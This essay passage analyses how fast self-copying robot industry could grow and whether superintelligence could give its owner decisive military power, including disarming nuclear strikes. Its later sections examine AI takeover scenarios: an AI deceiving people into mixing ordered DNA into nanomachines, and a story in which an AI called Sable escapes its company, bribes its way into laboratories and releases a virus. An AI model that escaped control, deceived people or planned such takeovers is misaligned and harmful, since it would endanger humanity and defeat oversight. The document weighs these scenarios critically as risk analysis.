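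Isolation from the internet protects some systems, but attackers can get past it. Stuxnet reached the plant at Natanz even though the plant had no internet connection. Such an attack requires detailed knowledge of the target, and the attacker may have no way to correct a mistake once the program is inside.

Differences between systems are probably a greater obstacle to a national attack. Suppose a country's power companies use five different control systems, and the attacker has a separate program for each, with a 60% chance of working. On average three of the five will work, but the chance that all five will is about 8%. A superintelligence might raise the chance for each program to 95%, which would raise the chance for all five to 77%. It would still have to find out what equipment every company used, and some of that information might not be on any computer it could reach.

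Victims also recover. After NotPetya, Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days. When hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within about six hours. If an attack cut off 80% of a country's power and engineers restored half of the missing supply every three days, only 10% of the country's power would still be off after nine days. Damage to machinery would last longer, since a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. The attacker could strike again, but would need to exploit flaws that the first attack had not revealed.

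Someone still has to take advantage of a power outage while it lasts. A program cannot occupy a capital or stop the other side from rebuilding its computers. It might give the attacker some physical force by taking over the opponent's drones or factory robots, but people near those machines could cut their power or destroy them. If an invading fleet needed the defender's radars to fail for two days, a single program might provide decisive help, but the attacker would first have to build the fleet.

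## How fast machines that build machines could supply large numbers

A factory that builds 10,000 robots a year would need a thousand years to build 10 million. If robots could do all the work of making more robots, including the mining, the power stations and the new factories, their number could keep doubling instead. An owner who starts with N0 robots and doubles them every T years has this many after t years:

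N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

Ten doublings multiply a stock of 10,000 robots by 1,024, to about 10 million. That takes ten years if the stock doubles every year, and ten weeks if it doubles every week.

When workshops can build copies of themselves, it matters much less whether a weapon is decisive in small numbers or only in large ones. A workshop that builds ten weapons a month needs more than forty years to build 5,000. If it also builds a copy of itself every year, and every copy does the same, together they will have built 5,000 in about five years. Reaching 5 million would take about ten more years, while a single workshop would need about 40,000.

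A workshop that is building weapons cannot also copy itself at full speed. The quickest way to get a very large arsenal is to build mostly workshops at first and switch to weapons near the end, which leaves the owner poorly armed until then.

The enemy may also attack the workshops. Destroying half of them once sets the owner back by one doubling time, which might be a year or a week. Steady attacks do more harm. If the number of workshops would otherwise double every year, destroying 30% of them each year cuts growth to 40% a year, and destroying half each year stops it.

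### Three stages and two estimates of a year

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this kind of growth an industrial explosion in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they describe as rough. They expect three stages: AI systems first direct human workers, then robots replace those workers, and finally machines far too small to see take over much of production.

In the first stage, which needs no new robots, workers would wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch what they did and advise them in real time. The best workers in a firm produce up to twice as much as the average, and the best firms about three times as much. Davidson and Hadshar think AI could bring everyone closer to those levels, and that office workers who lost their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these three factors gives a twelvefold gain in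 output, which they round to tenfold. In a summary also titled *The industrial explosion*, they expect this gain within a few years.

The first two factors probably overlap, because firms with better workers are also more productive. Some of the best firms' advantage must also come from better machines, which a firm can't get from advice. But even a fivefold gain would equal more than two doublings.

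For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. The first compares the value of factories with what they produce in a year. The note gives US manufacturing output in 2022 as $2.6 billion and the physical capital used as $5.4 billion, but both figures should be in trillions. Opportimes (2026) lists the Commerce Department's output figure for that year as $2,650 billion, and FRED's *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026) gives $2,281 billion at 2017 prices. The capital figure cannot be in billions either, because American hotels and other lodgings alone held $579 billion of fixed assets that year, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*.

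The slip does not affect the result, because only the ratio matters. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives just over two years for the factories to produce their own value. Davidson and Hadshar think AI control could shorten this by a factor of two to four, and that working day and night would make up for the labour costs the calculation ignores. That brings the estimate to a year or less. But the estimate leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories, which would have to double too.

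The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would produce $240,000 worth of labour a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

But today's prices spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years of production. For all of industry to double in one year, each new factory has to earn back most of its cost in that year, so the factory's share of each robot's cost is about ten times as large. Building factories in a hurry also costs more. These corrections raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, but saving the wages of human engineers and managers brings it back to about one year.

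One method starts from two years and the other from five months. They reach the same answer only after several loose corrections, so their agreement is weak evidence. One line near the end of the note even puts the initial doubling time at "a few years".

### How doublings could get shorter

Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. If the cost of building a robot halves, the same industry can build twice as many, and the stock of robots grows twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost to halve after every one to five doublings of the stock, based on the records of other industries. The figure for the economy as a whole is about three doublings.

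If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, ten doublings take 5.4 years. The first three take a year each, the next three six months each, the three after that three months each, and the tenth about six weeks.

| Growth rate doubles | From 10,000 to 10 million | From 10,000 to 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 years | 20 years |
| After every five doublings | 7.5 years | 9.4 years |
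| After every three doublings | 5.4 years | 5.9 years |
| After every doubling | 2 years | 2 years |

When growth accelerates like this, the second thousandfold increase takes much less time than the first. But the formula cannot hold forever, because in the case with three doublings it gives an infinite number of robots after six years.

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate how quickly robots could double in number. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it must be physically possible for things with brains to copy themselves that quickly. They prefer these examples to bacteria, which can double in hours but may be too simple to build anything complicated. They conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

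They also extend the learning curves until energy runs out, at roughly 100 trillion robots. Their middle estimate for the doubling time by then is a few hours, and their most aggressive is less than a second, which suggests that such extrapolations tell us little. The comparison with flies is also weak evidence, because a fly grows on fruit that a tree has already made, while a robot industry would have to make steel from ore and chips from sand.

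### What 402 industries buy from each other

Suppose assembling a robot takes three months of another robot's work, and producing its metal, motors and electricity takes nine months more. Each robot then needs a year to make another. Counting only the assembly would give an estimate of three months.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tried to count all of this indirect work in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and companion tables that list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. Binder assumed that robots and computer chips do all the work now done by people, then used a method by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow.

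The estimated doubling time for output was roughly one year, or well under two years once construction time was included. Tables for other rich countries gave similar results. Even making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the doubling time, because they are a small part of total output.

This is far faster than today's economy, which doubles every few decades. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces what has worn out. Building many more factories makes little sense without workers to staff them, but robots would remove that limit. Binder calculates that if the robots' owners reinvested only half of the output, the economy would still double every 20 months.

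His calculation assumes AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, but not superintelligence or new inventions. He considers several limits on growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other tasks could move to that one. Doing without fossil fuels would push the doubling time closer to two years. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in mineral prices would not slow growth much.

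Today's economy would start more slowly, because it has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to build more. In a simpler model of the transition, Binder finds that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production could rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, but total output would take several years to double.

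Binder's estimate is the best of these because it includes the suppliers, but the tables describe average production in 2017, when nobody was trying to double everything at once. They do not show whether a shortage of one machine or component would delay all the rest. The estimates are also not fully independent, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their comparison of factories and output.

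### What a two-year lead would be worth

Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. More generally, a lead of L years multiplies production by 2^(L/T), where T is the doubling time in years. A six-month lead would multiply production by about 1.4 if doubling took a year, and by 64 if it took a month.

Four times the production could give a side a large advantage in battle. Under Lanchester's square law, a side outnumbered four to one needs weapons 16 times as good to fight to a draw.

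But a two-year lead gives four times the rival's output only after both sides have reached full speed. If output takes four years to double at first, as Binder expects for electricity, the lead gives only 1.4 times the rival's output at that stage. A rival that starts two years late with four times as many factories would match the leader's output once both are at full speed.

The country with the best AI may not have the most factories. Chinese companies shipped over 40,000 humanoid robots between January and June 2026, 97% of the world total, according to an industry body quoted in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026). *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a much lower count for the same months. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and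 the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

### Converting existing factories

Existing factories might supply the first large stock of robots much sooner than robots could build new factories. Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, made this argument in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Manufacturers produce only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, but more than 60 million cars. Shulman estimated that the same weight of machinery would be enough for a billion human-sized robots a year. His arithmetic is right if a car weighs about 1.5 tonnes, which allows 90 kilograms for each robot.

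Shulman also expects people to do the physical work that robots can't do at first. A worker with no training could follow an AI system's instructions through a phone and headset. Even in a factory, he says, people spend much of their time looking and deciding rather than moving things. Once robots could do more physical work than people, he thinks the number of robots might double in months.

During the Second World War, the United States increased weapons production quickly by converting existing factories. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, find that American fighter production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the war effort and 2.8 a year during it, while tank production grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year. At these rates, fighter production doubled every eight months and tank production in under six, both faster than Binder's automated economy.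 This growth was possible because car factories and their workers were already available, and it slows once every suitable plant has switched. Synthetic rubber, which had almost no existing industry to convert, took four years to scale up.

Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an American car plant to make robots would take 6 to 10 months. About 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas could make 10 million humanoids a year, so floor space is not a serious obstacle. But reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint, are in short supply. A typical humanoid in their study needs six reducers of one kind, of which the world makes about 3 million a year, and four of another, of which it makes about 2 million. A year's output of either kind is enough for only about 500,000 robots, one two-thousandth of Shulman's billion.

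Reducer makers do not need the ultra-clean rooms that chipmakers do, so they could expand fairly quickly. If demand soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, but more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They consider 100 to 200 million drones a year, which may matter more to an army, achievable by the same date, and a billion very hard. These estimates assume ordinary people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots.

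### The robots of AI 2027

In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, robot production grows much faster. By mid-2028 a superintelligent AI system manages special economic zones in the United States, where it tells workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses how to build each factory. China creates similar zones. Companies convert existing plants to make robots, and the robots help build better plants. By the end of 2028, production reaches a million robots a month.

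That would be 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière would expect that rate only if things went very well for three years, but the scenario reaches it in about one year. Starting from the shipments of early 2026, production would have to double about every four months. Superintelligent managers might achieve that, but they would still need reducers.

In the scenario, the zones would take about a year to double on their own, but they double faster because they can buy from the rest of the economy. One reason given for this estimate is that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. That is only a loose guide, since the factory produces cars and not car factories. The scenario also says that it basically agrees with the Forethought report *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), so the report's similar figure is not a separate confirmation.

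AI Futures Project has since revised its dates more than once. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is still later than in the scenario, where AI is far beyond the best humans in every field by mid-2028. Later in 2026, the group judged that progress was running at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

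AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and supposes that it would otherwise arrive in 2030. Without the delay, the world would reach a million robots a month around 2031, if mass production still followed superintelligence by about a year.

### Whether robots can do all the work

This growth cannot start until robots can do nearly every job in the chain. In the 1980s General Motors tried to run a factory in Saginaw, Michigan, without human workers, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived*. The robots could not tell one car model from another or paint properly, costs ran far over budget, and the company eventually closed the plant. Better AI should help with those failures, but there were still only 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024.

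Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, reports that Chinese production of humanoid robots has exceeded proven demand, and that makers must now show that the robots work reliably and cheaply enough. Denain and Rivière think most buyers so far have wanted them for research or marketing.

A doubling time of a year is not unusual for a small new industry, even with human workers. In a Bank of America forecast reported by Fortune (2026), shipments of humanoid robots rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, doubling about every 13 months. Keeping up that pace after robots had become a large part of the economy would be new.

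Even a sceptical forecast can imply fairly fast doubling. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one participant expected it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. If the first 10,000 came quickly, reaching those totals would take 13 to 17 more doublings, or one every seven to 18 months. The larger disagreement is about when the first capable robot will exist, and this participant did not think today's humanoids were anywhere close.

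### Nanotechnology

Small machines could in principle copy themselves much faster than large ones. A metre-long arm moving at a metre per second makes about one stroke a second. A 100-nanometre arm moving at the same speed could make 10 million. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, used this kind of reasoning in *Nanosystems* (1992) to argue for nanotechnology in the strong sense of machines that build with atomic precision. He described tiny factories with belts, gears and arms that would press reactive molecules together at chosen points to make almost anything, including more factories.

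If a machine could build copies of itself, one might be enough to produce any number of others. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If a machine of that weight copied itself every hour, and every copy did the same, there would be about a tonne of machines after 60 doublings, or two and a half days, given enough raw material and energy. Some scenarios in which an AI system takes over the world depend on such machines.

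Drexler's best evidence is the living cell. Every cell contains molecular machines called ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and join small molecules in the right order to make proteins. Shulman notes that some bacteria can divide every 20 to 60 minutes, though only with abundant food and ideal conditions. Some bacteria that live on sunlight can double in a day or less. Cells therefore prove that molecular machines can copy themselves quickly, but not that machines can do so with hard materials such as diamond, since cells are soft and rely on molecules drifting in water until they meet.

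The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley criticized Drexler's idea in 2001. He argued that controlling a chemical reaction would take more tiny fingers than could fit in the space, and that atoms would stick to the fingers instead of going where they should.

Drexler replied in a published exchange in 2003 that his machines would not need such fingers, just as a ribosome does not. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make many of the materials industry uses. Drexler said his machines would work without water, by holding molecules firmly in position. Smalley's objection about fingers seems not to apply to Drexler's design, but he was right that the cell is not a precedent for it.

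Errors are a more measurable problem. If a device has a billion atoms and one placement in a million goes wrong, each copy contains about a thousand misplaced atoms, and some of them may ruin it. Ribosomes make roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps, but cells survive by continually breaking down faulty proteins and making new ones. Drexler calculated that stiff machines could make far fewer mistakes. The US National Research Council reviewed the idea in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency of such systems.

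Experiments have not gone far enough to settle the question. In an early computer simulation, a tool meant to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed four times out of five, but in a later simulation it worked every time. The physicist Philip Moriarty began laboratory work on the idea at the University of Nottingham in 2008. After ten months his group had only a few images of the diamond surface, too blurred to show whether an atom was in the right place. They switched to silicon and had more success.

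A superintelligence could run better simulations and learn more from each test, but it might still need many tests in sequence. If a working design took 1,000 day-long rounds of testing, each depending on the result of the last, the work would take almost three years. More laboratories would shorten this only if they could test several possible next steps at once.

The first device would also need an ordinary supply chain of vacuum chambers, microscopes and very pure chemicals, and its copies would need raw materials and power. If making a kilogram of machines took 10 kilowatt-hours, 1,000 tonnes of them would need 10 gigawatts to double in an hour, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce. From then on, the machines could multiply only as fast as they or someone else built power stations.

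Shulman expects technology to surpass biology in some important ways eventually, but he prefers not to rely on Drexler's proposals because he thinks ordinary robots lead to many of the same conclusions. That seems sensible, since companies are already trying to build the factory robots that yearly doubling requires, but nobody has demonstrated the kind of manufacturing that Drexler's machines would need to double hourly.

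## Whether a few new weapons could disarm a nuclear state

A state could destroy all of a rival's aircraft, ships and tanks and still not dominate it if the rival had a few nuclear missiles left that could reach the state's cities. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) therefore argues that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

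Disarming a nuclear state is very hard because the attacker has to stop nearly every nuclear weapon, while a few surviving weapons may be enough for the defender. An attacker who destroyed 298 of 300 missiles could still lose two cities, and most modern warheads are several times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A disarming strike is meant to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. Suppose the opponent has 300 launchers, the attacker knows where each one is, and each attacking weapon has a 90% chance of destroying its target.

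| Weapons sent at each launcher | Weapons in all | Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 90% | 30 | almost zero |
| 2 | 600 | 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 3 | 900 | 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 launchers, three survive on average, and the chance that none survives is only about 5% (0.99^300). That success rate would be excellent against bridges, but for a 95% chance of destroying every launcher, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.98% against each one, or one failure in roughly 5,850 attempts.

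Extra weapons help only if they are aimed at the right place. If the attacker has a 1% chance of being wrong about the location of each of 300 launchers, its chance of destroying them all is at most about 5%, however many weapons it sends.

Missile defence could stop some of the warheads that survive a strike. Suppose each launcher holds one missile with one warhead, and the defence stops 99% of warheads. Against 1,000 warheads, the defence alone would let through ten on average. But after a strike with a 99% chance of destroying each of the 300 launchers, there would be a 97% chance that no warheads got through. Submarines are harder to defend against. Sam Winter-Levy, a national security researcher, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The same defence would have only a 13% chance of stopping all 200.

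World domination would also require disarming more than one country. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and an attacker among them with a 95% chance of disarming each of the other eight would have a 66% chance of disarming them all.

### A weakness that all the launchers share

The table assumes that destroying one launcher makes it no easier to destroy the next, but launchers that rely on the same command system could all fail together.

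Suppose no launcher can fire without an order from one command system, and an attacker's program has a 99% chance of disabling that system. On average, three of the 300 launchers could still fire, as before. But either all of them could fire or none could, and the chance that none could is 99%, compared with 5% for an attack with 600 warheads.

Nuclear states know this and have built backups. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, according to Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who joined Winter-Levy on 80,000 Hours. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand for the same purpose. Winter-Levy describes it as automatic, but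 Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that it only passes launch authority to people in a bunker, who decide whether to launch. An attacker with a 90% chance of blocking each of four independent ways to order retaliation would have a 66% chance of blocking all four.

Blocking the orders also leaves the weapons intact, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a joint volume from Perry World House and RAND. He expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A cyberattack might delay retaliation while the attacker did this with other weapons, but that would take a large number of them.

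### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines on patrol are few, but they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could improve sensors and analysis enough to find even the quietest of today's submarines (*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this a "transparent ocean" and lists it among the inventions that might erode mutual deterrence.

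Finding and following a nuclear state's submarines would probably take a great many devices. If one underwater drone could watch 100 square miles, covering 20 million square miles would take 200,000 of them, plus replacements for those that ran out of power. Opponents could sabotage drones near their own coasts. Pimpale would also search with large fleets of radar and laser satellites, but he thinks only underwater drones could keep following a submarine once the satellites had spotted it.

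A geographical bottleneck can greatly narrow the search for submarines. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, Soviet submarines were fairly noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Pimpale writes that the United States could track almost all of the Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at this, but says it was never good enough for a disarming strike. Both can be right, because even one untracked submarine could destroy many cities.

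Russia and China also carry some of their missiles on trucks, which can move between tunnels, bridges and other hiding places. An attacker might need few new devices to find the trucks. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, so better software might be enough to locate them. Rivals might not notice the improvement.

To destroy the trucks, the attacker in most public studies uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a truck might be. Better software would shrink that area, but the defender could offset this by driving faster, covering roads with netting, or building decoys. If 100 launchers drove among 900 convincing decoys, the attacker would need ten times as many weapons.

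Aschenbrenner also imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that would slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces. The attacker would have to build and deliver the drones and keep them powered, all without the other side noticing.

### Interceptors by the thousand

The United States has only 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a success rate of about 55%, according to Pimpale. Four interceptors fired at one warhead would have a 96% chance of stopping it. At four per warhead, the 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads, with a 63% chance of stopping them all. A single missile that released one warhead and ten convincing decoys would use up all 44.

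Pimpale therefore considers thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. Satellites in low orbits constantly circle the Earth, so only a small share would be near any particular launch. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would have to build millions of interceptors to send thousands at each missile in an arsenal of 1,000.

Going from 44 interceptors to 100,000 takes about 11 doublings. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could become able to disarm its rivals in two to five years. To have the interceptors by then, it would have to double their number every two to five months. Converting existing missile factories could speed up the first few doublings, but the required pace would still be much faster than the yearly doubling Binder estimates for an automated economy.

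### Whether AI would make it affordable

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that cost, rather than the laws of physics, has made disarming strikes impractical. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as its rival. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would spend only a tenth as much.

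That example depends on a hundredfold fall in price, but the article forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. An interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and the defender would need more than one per missile because some would miss, some would hit decoys and some would be on the wrong side of the Earth.

Even the tenfold fall in cost looks hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration, and the remaining 31–51% on production. If AI made all the research, development and administration free, total costs would fall by only a half to two-thirds. To reach a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to eliminate between two-thirds and four-fifths of the production cost. Some of the production cost is office work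 too, and Pimpale notes that instruments priced at over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But a hundredfold reduction would probably also require robots, which he leaves out of his forecast.

### Fearon's reply

Fearon doubts that AI, even superintelligence, would allow either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect missile defence. One reason is that the defender can respond to each new threat, often without advanced AI of its own.

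A state that feared for its missile submarines could keep some in a large inland lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy submarine hunters. It could disconnect its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. If an enemy's missile defences became nearly perfect, the state could deliver bombs some other way. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A general could even choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, which an AI system without access to the room could not predict.

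Fearon also argues that nobody could test the plan. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that had to work together the first time. If there were 1,000 steps and each had a 99.9% chance of success, there would be only a 37% chance that they all succeeded.

The required reliability would be very hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a weapon fails no more than once in 5,850 attempts, the attacker would need about 17,500 tests in a row without a failure. The attacker could run that many simulations, but they would contain the attacker's mistakes about where the launchers were and how the enemy would react. The difficulty of demonstrating reliability is probably Fearon's better argument, because it holds even if some of the countermeasures fail.

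Pimpale accepts that countermeasures exist but expects the side with better AI to adapt faster. That seems less likely for approaches that need large numbers of weapons. Everyone would see 100,000 interceptors going into orbit, and netting and decoys take less time to make. Better image analysis or a new cyberattack could come without warning, but neither would destroy the nuclear weapons by itself.

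*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of, and that this difficulty does not make it improbable. Fearon concedes that an AI system able to control the minds of leaders or commanders would defeat his argument, but he considers this fanciful. The objection is a good reason to be less confident in his argument, but it does not identify a method of disarming a nuclear state that would work.

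The answer also depends on how much damage the attacker would accept. Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute between scholars who think any surviving weapons make a first strike pointless and American planners who see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 launchers has only a 5% chance of destroying them all, but a 92% chance of leaving five or fewer.

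Fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous long before anyone could carry one out. A worried government might let lower-ranking officers launch its missiles, which would make an accident more likely. Katzke and Futerman think such a government might also attack the data centres and chip factories of the country leading the race to superintelligence before that country finished building it.

### An AI system that does not fear retaliation

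Nuclear weapons deter governments because leaders do not want to lose their cities, their people or their own lives. An AI system acting on its own might not care about any of these. Fearon leaves this case open, writing that he has no considered view on AI systems with their own agency.

Only weapons that could destroy something it needed would threaten such a system. Suppose it runs in 20 data centres and can survive with one, while its human opponents know where all 20 are and are willing to bomb them. If each missile can destroy one data centre, the system has to leave its opponents fewer than 20 missiles. Against 300 launchers, a 95% success rate per launcher would give it about an 88% chance of doing so. A government that wanted the same chance of leaving no missiles would need a success rate of about 99.96%.

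Humans might also struggle to target such a system, because many of the data centres would be in their own countries, some near large cities. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet, or send copies to foreign governments and promise to help those governments dominate the world.

But the AI system would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and a nuclear war could wreck the industries that supply them without hitting any data centres. Until robots could do all the work in those industries, even an AI system that cared nothing for human lives would have a strong reason to avoid a large nuclear war.

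## Arguments over which pattern a superintelligence would follow

Bostrom imagines an AI system that prepares in secret and then strikes suddenly. It might use self-copying weapons built with biotechnology or nanotechnology. The first stock could be microscopic because, he writes, one self-copying device would be enough to start the process. The system might first scatter such devices around the world, too thinly for anyone to notice. At a set time they would multiply into tiny factories on every square metre of the globe, making nerve gas or mosquito-like robots.

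In this scenario, Bostrom's attacker has to make very few units itself, but the attack uses more than any army ever has. The Earth's surface is about 510 trillion square metres, so one factory per square metre would mean some 50 million times as many units as Ukraine's yearly output of drones. Reaching that number from a single device takes 49 doublings, which is two days if each doubling takes an hour and seven weeks if each takes a day. If the system had already placed one device in every square kilometre, it would need only 20 more doublings.

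Bostrom explains how a superintelligence might get its first device by repeating a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s. The system emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, then uses payment or deception to get someone to mix the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a primitive machine, which builds better ones. Bostrom thinks one human helper would probably be enough for the whole covert stage.

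This plan needs almost no factory, but it assumes that the system can design a working machine with few experiments, or with experiments that nobody recognises. The online essay *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* disputes this, arguing that most of what the system would have to learn is specific to nanomachines, so it could not collect the data during unrelated work. The essay concedes that a system with more time might hide its experiments.

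Bostrom warns readers not to take the details of the story seriously. He argues that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan, so any plan a human can describe shows only the least it could do. That holds if the human's plan would work, but if the mixture in the beaker would do nothing, the story gives little evidence of what a superintelligence could achieve.

In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to an earlier step in the argument. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. One answer is that human power grew mostly from knowledge accumulated over thousands of years, and an AI system would start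 with nearly all of the knowledge that people have written down.

### Weapons that nobody can foresee

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect a superintelligence to win by methods that people do not know are possible. They compare humanity to an Aztec warrior who sees a Spanish ship and cannot imagine a gun. They also imagine a military adviser in 1825 who learns that a portal to 2025 is about to open. The adviser could not say what weapons would come through, but should still expect to lose.

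Both comparisons give the stronger side ready-made weapons. The army from 2025, for example, brings everything modern factories have built for it. A superintelligence would be more like a single engineer sent from 2025 to 1825 with a good library. The engineer would know how a machine gun works but would have to make one with the steel and tools of 1825.

The Spanish brought their guns from Europe, and local allies and a smallpox epidemic also helped them. The comparison shows that people can lose to something they could not have predicted, but it is weak evidence that a few weapons would be enough when the attacker has to produce them inside the defender's economy.

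Their refrigerator example is better. A blacksmith a thousand years ago could have built a simple refrigerator from a modern design, and would have been surprised when it produced cold air. With new knowledge, people can therefore get unexpected results from old tools. But people spent about two centuries learning from experiments how gases behave before anyone built a practical refrigerator, and a superintelligence would need some way to get equivalent knowledge.

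Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could learn very quickly. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in about five weeks. Their "best wild guess" is that it could learn to write DNA for its own custom organisms in under a week. It would rely on simulations, draw every possible conclusion from existing data, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

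Suppose a project takes people ten years, with eight spent thinking and two waiting for experiments. A system that thinks 10,000 times as fast would finish the thinking in about seven hours, but the experiments would still take two years. Faster thinking can shorten those two years only if it replaces some of the experiments or allows more of them to run at once.

The book's best evidence that it can is protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. In 2006 Yudkowsky described a takeover in which a superintelligence would need to predict the shapes of some carefully chosen proteins. Critics called this fantasy. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold programs, which are far from superintelligent, now predict the shapes of almost all natural proteins.

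Yudkowsky was right, and researchers have since used AI to design new proteins as well. But AlphaFold made many further experiments unnecessary because it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over about 50 years. How far a superintelligence could go without new experiments therefore depends partly on whether people have already collected the right data, which probably varies a great deal between fields.

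A review in Lawfare calls the book's main thesis unproven. One question it says the authors have not settled, and perhaps cannot settle, is whether a hostile AI system would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

The book's story about an AI system called Sable depends much more on existing industry than the book's general argument does. Sable escapes from its company, steals or rents computers, takes jobs as a remote programmer, and gets access to biological laboratories through bribes and persuasion. After about five months, it releases a cancer-causing virus that copies itself, so Sable doesn't need a weapons factory.

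Sable could have killed nearly everyone, but it still needs people to mine metal and make robots and chips. It therefore offers cures, and the survivors give it most of the world's computing power. Over more than two years, robot factories replace the workers who have died. The self-copying weapon puts Sable in control, but Sable needs mass production before it can do without people.

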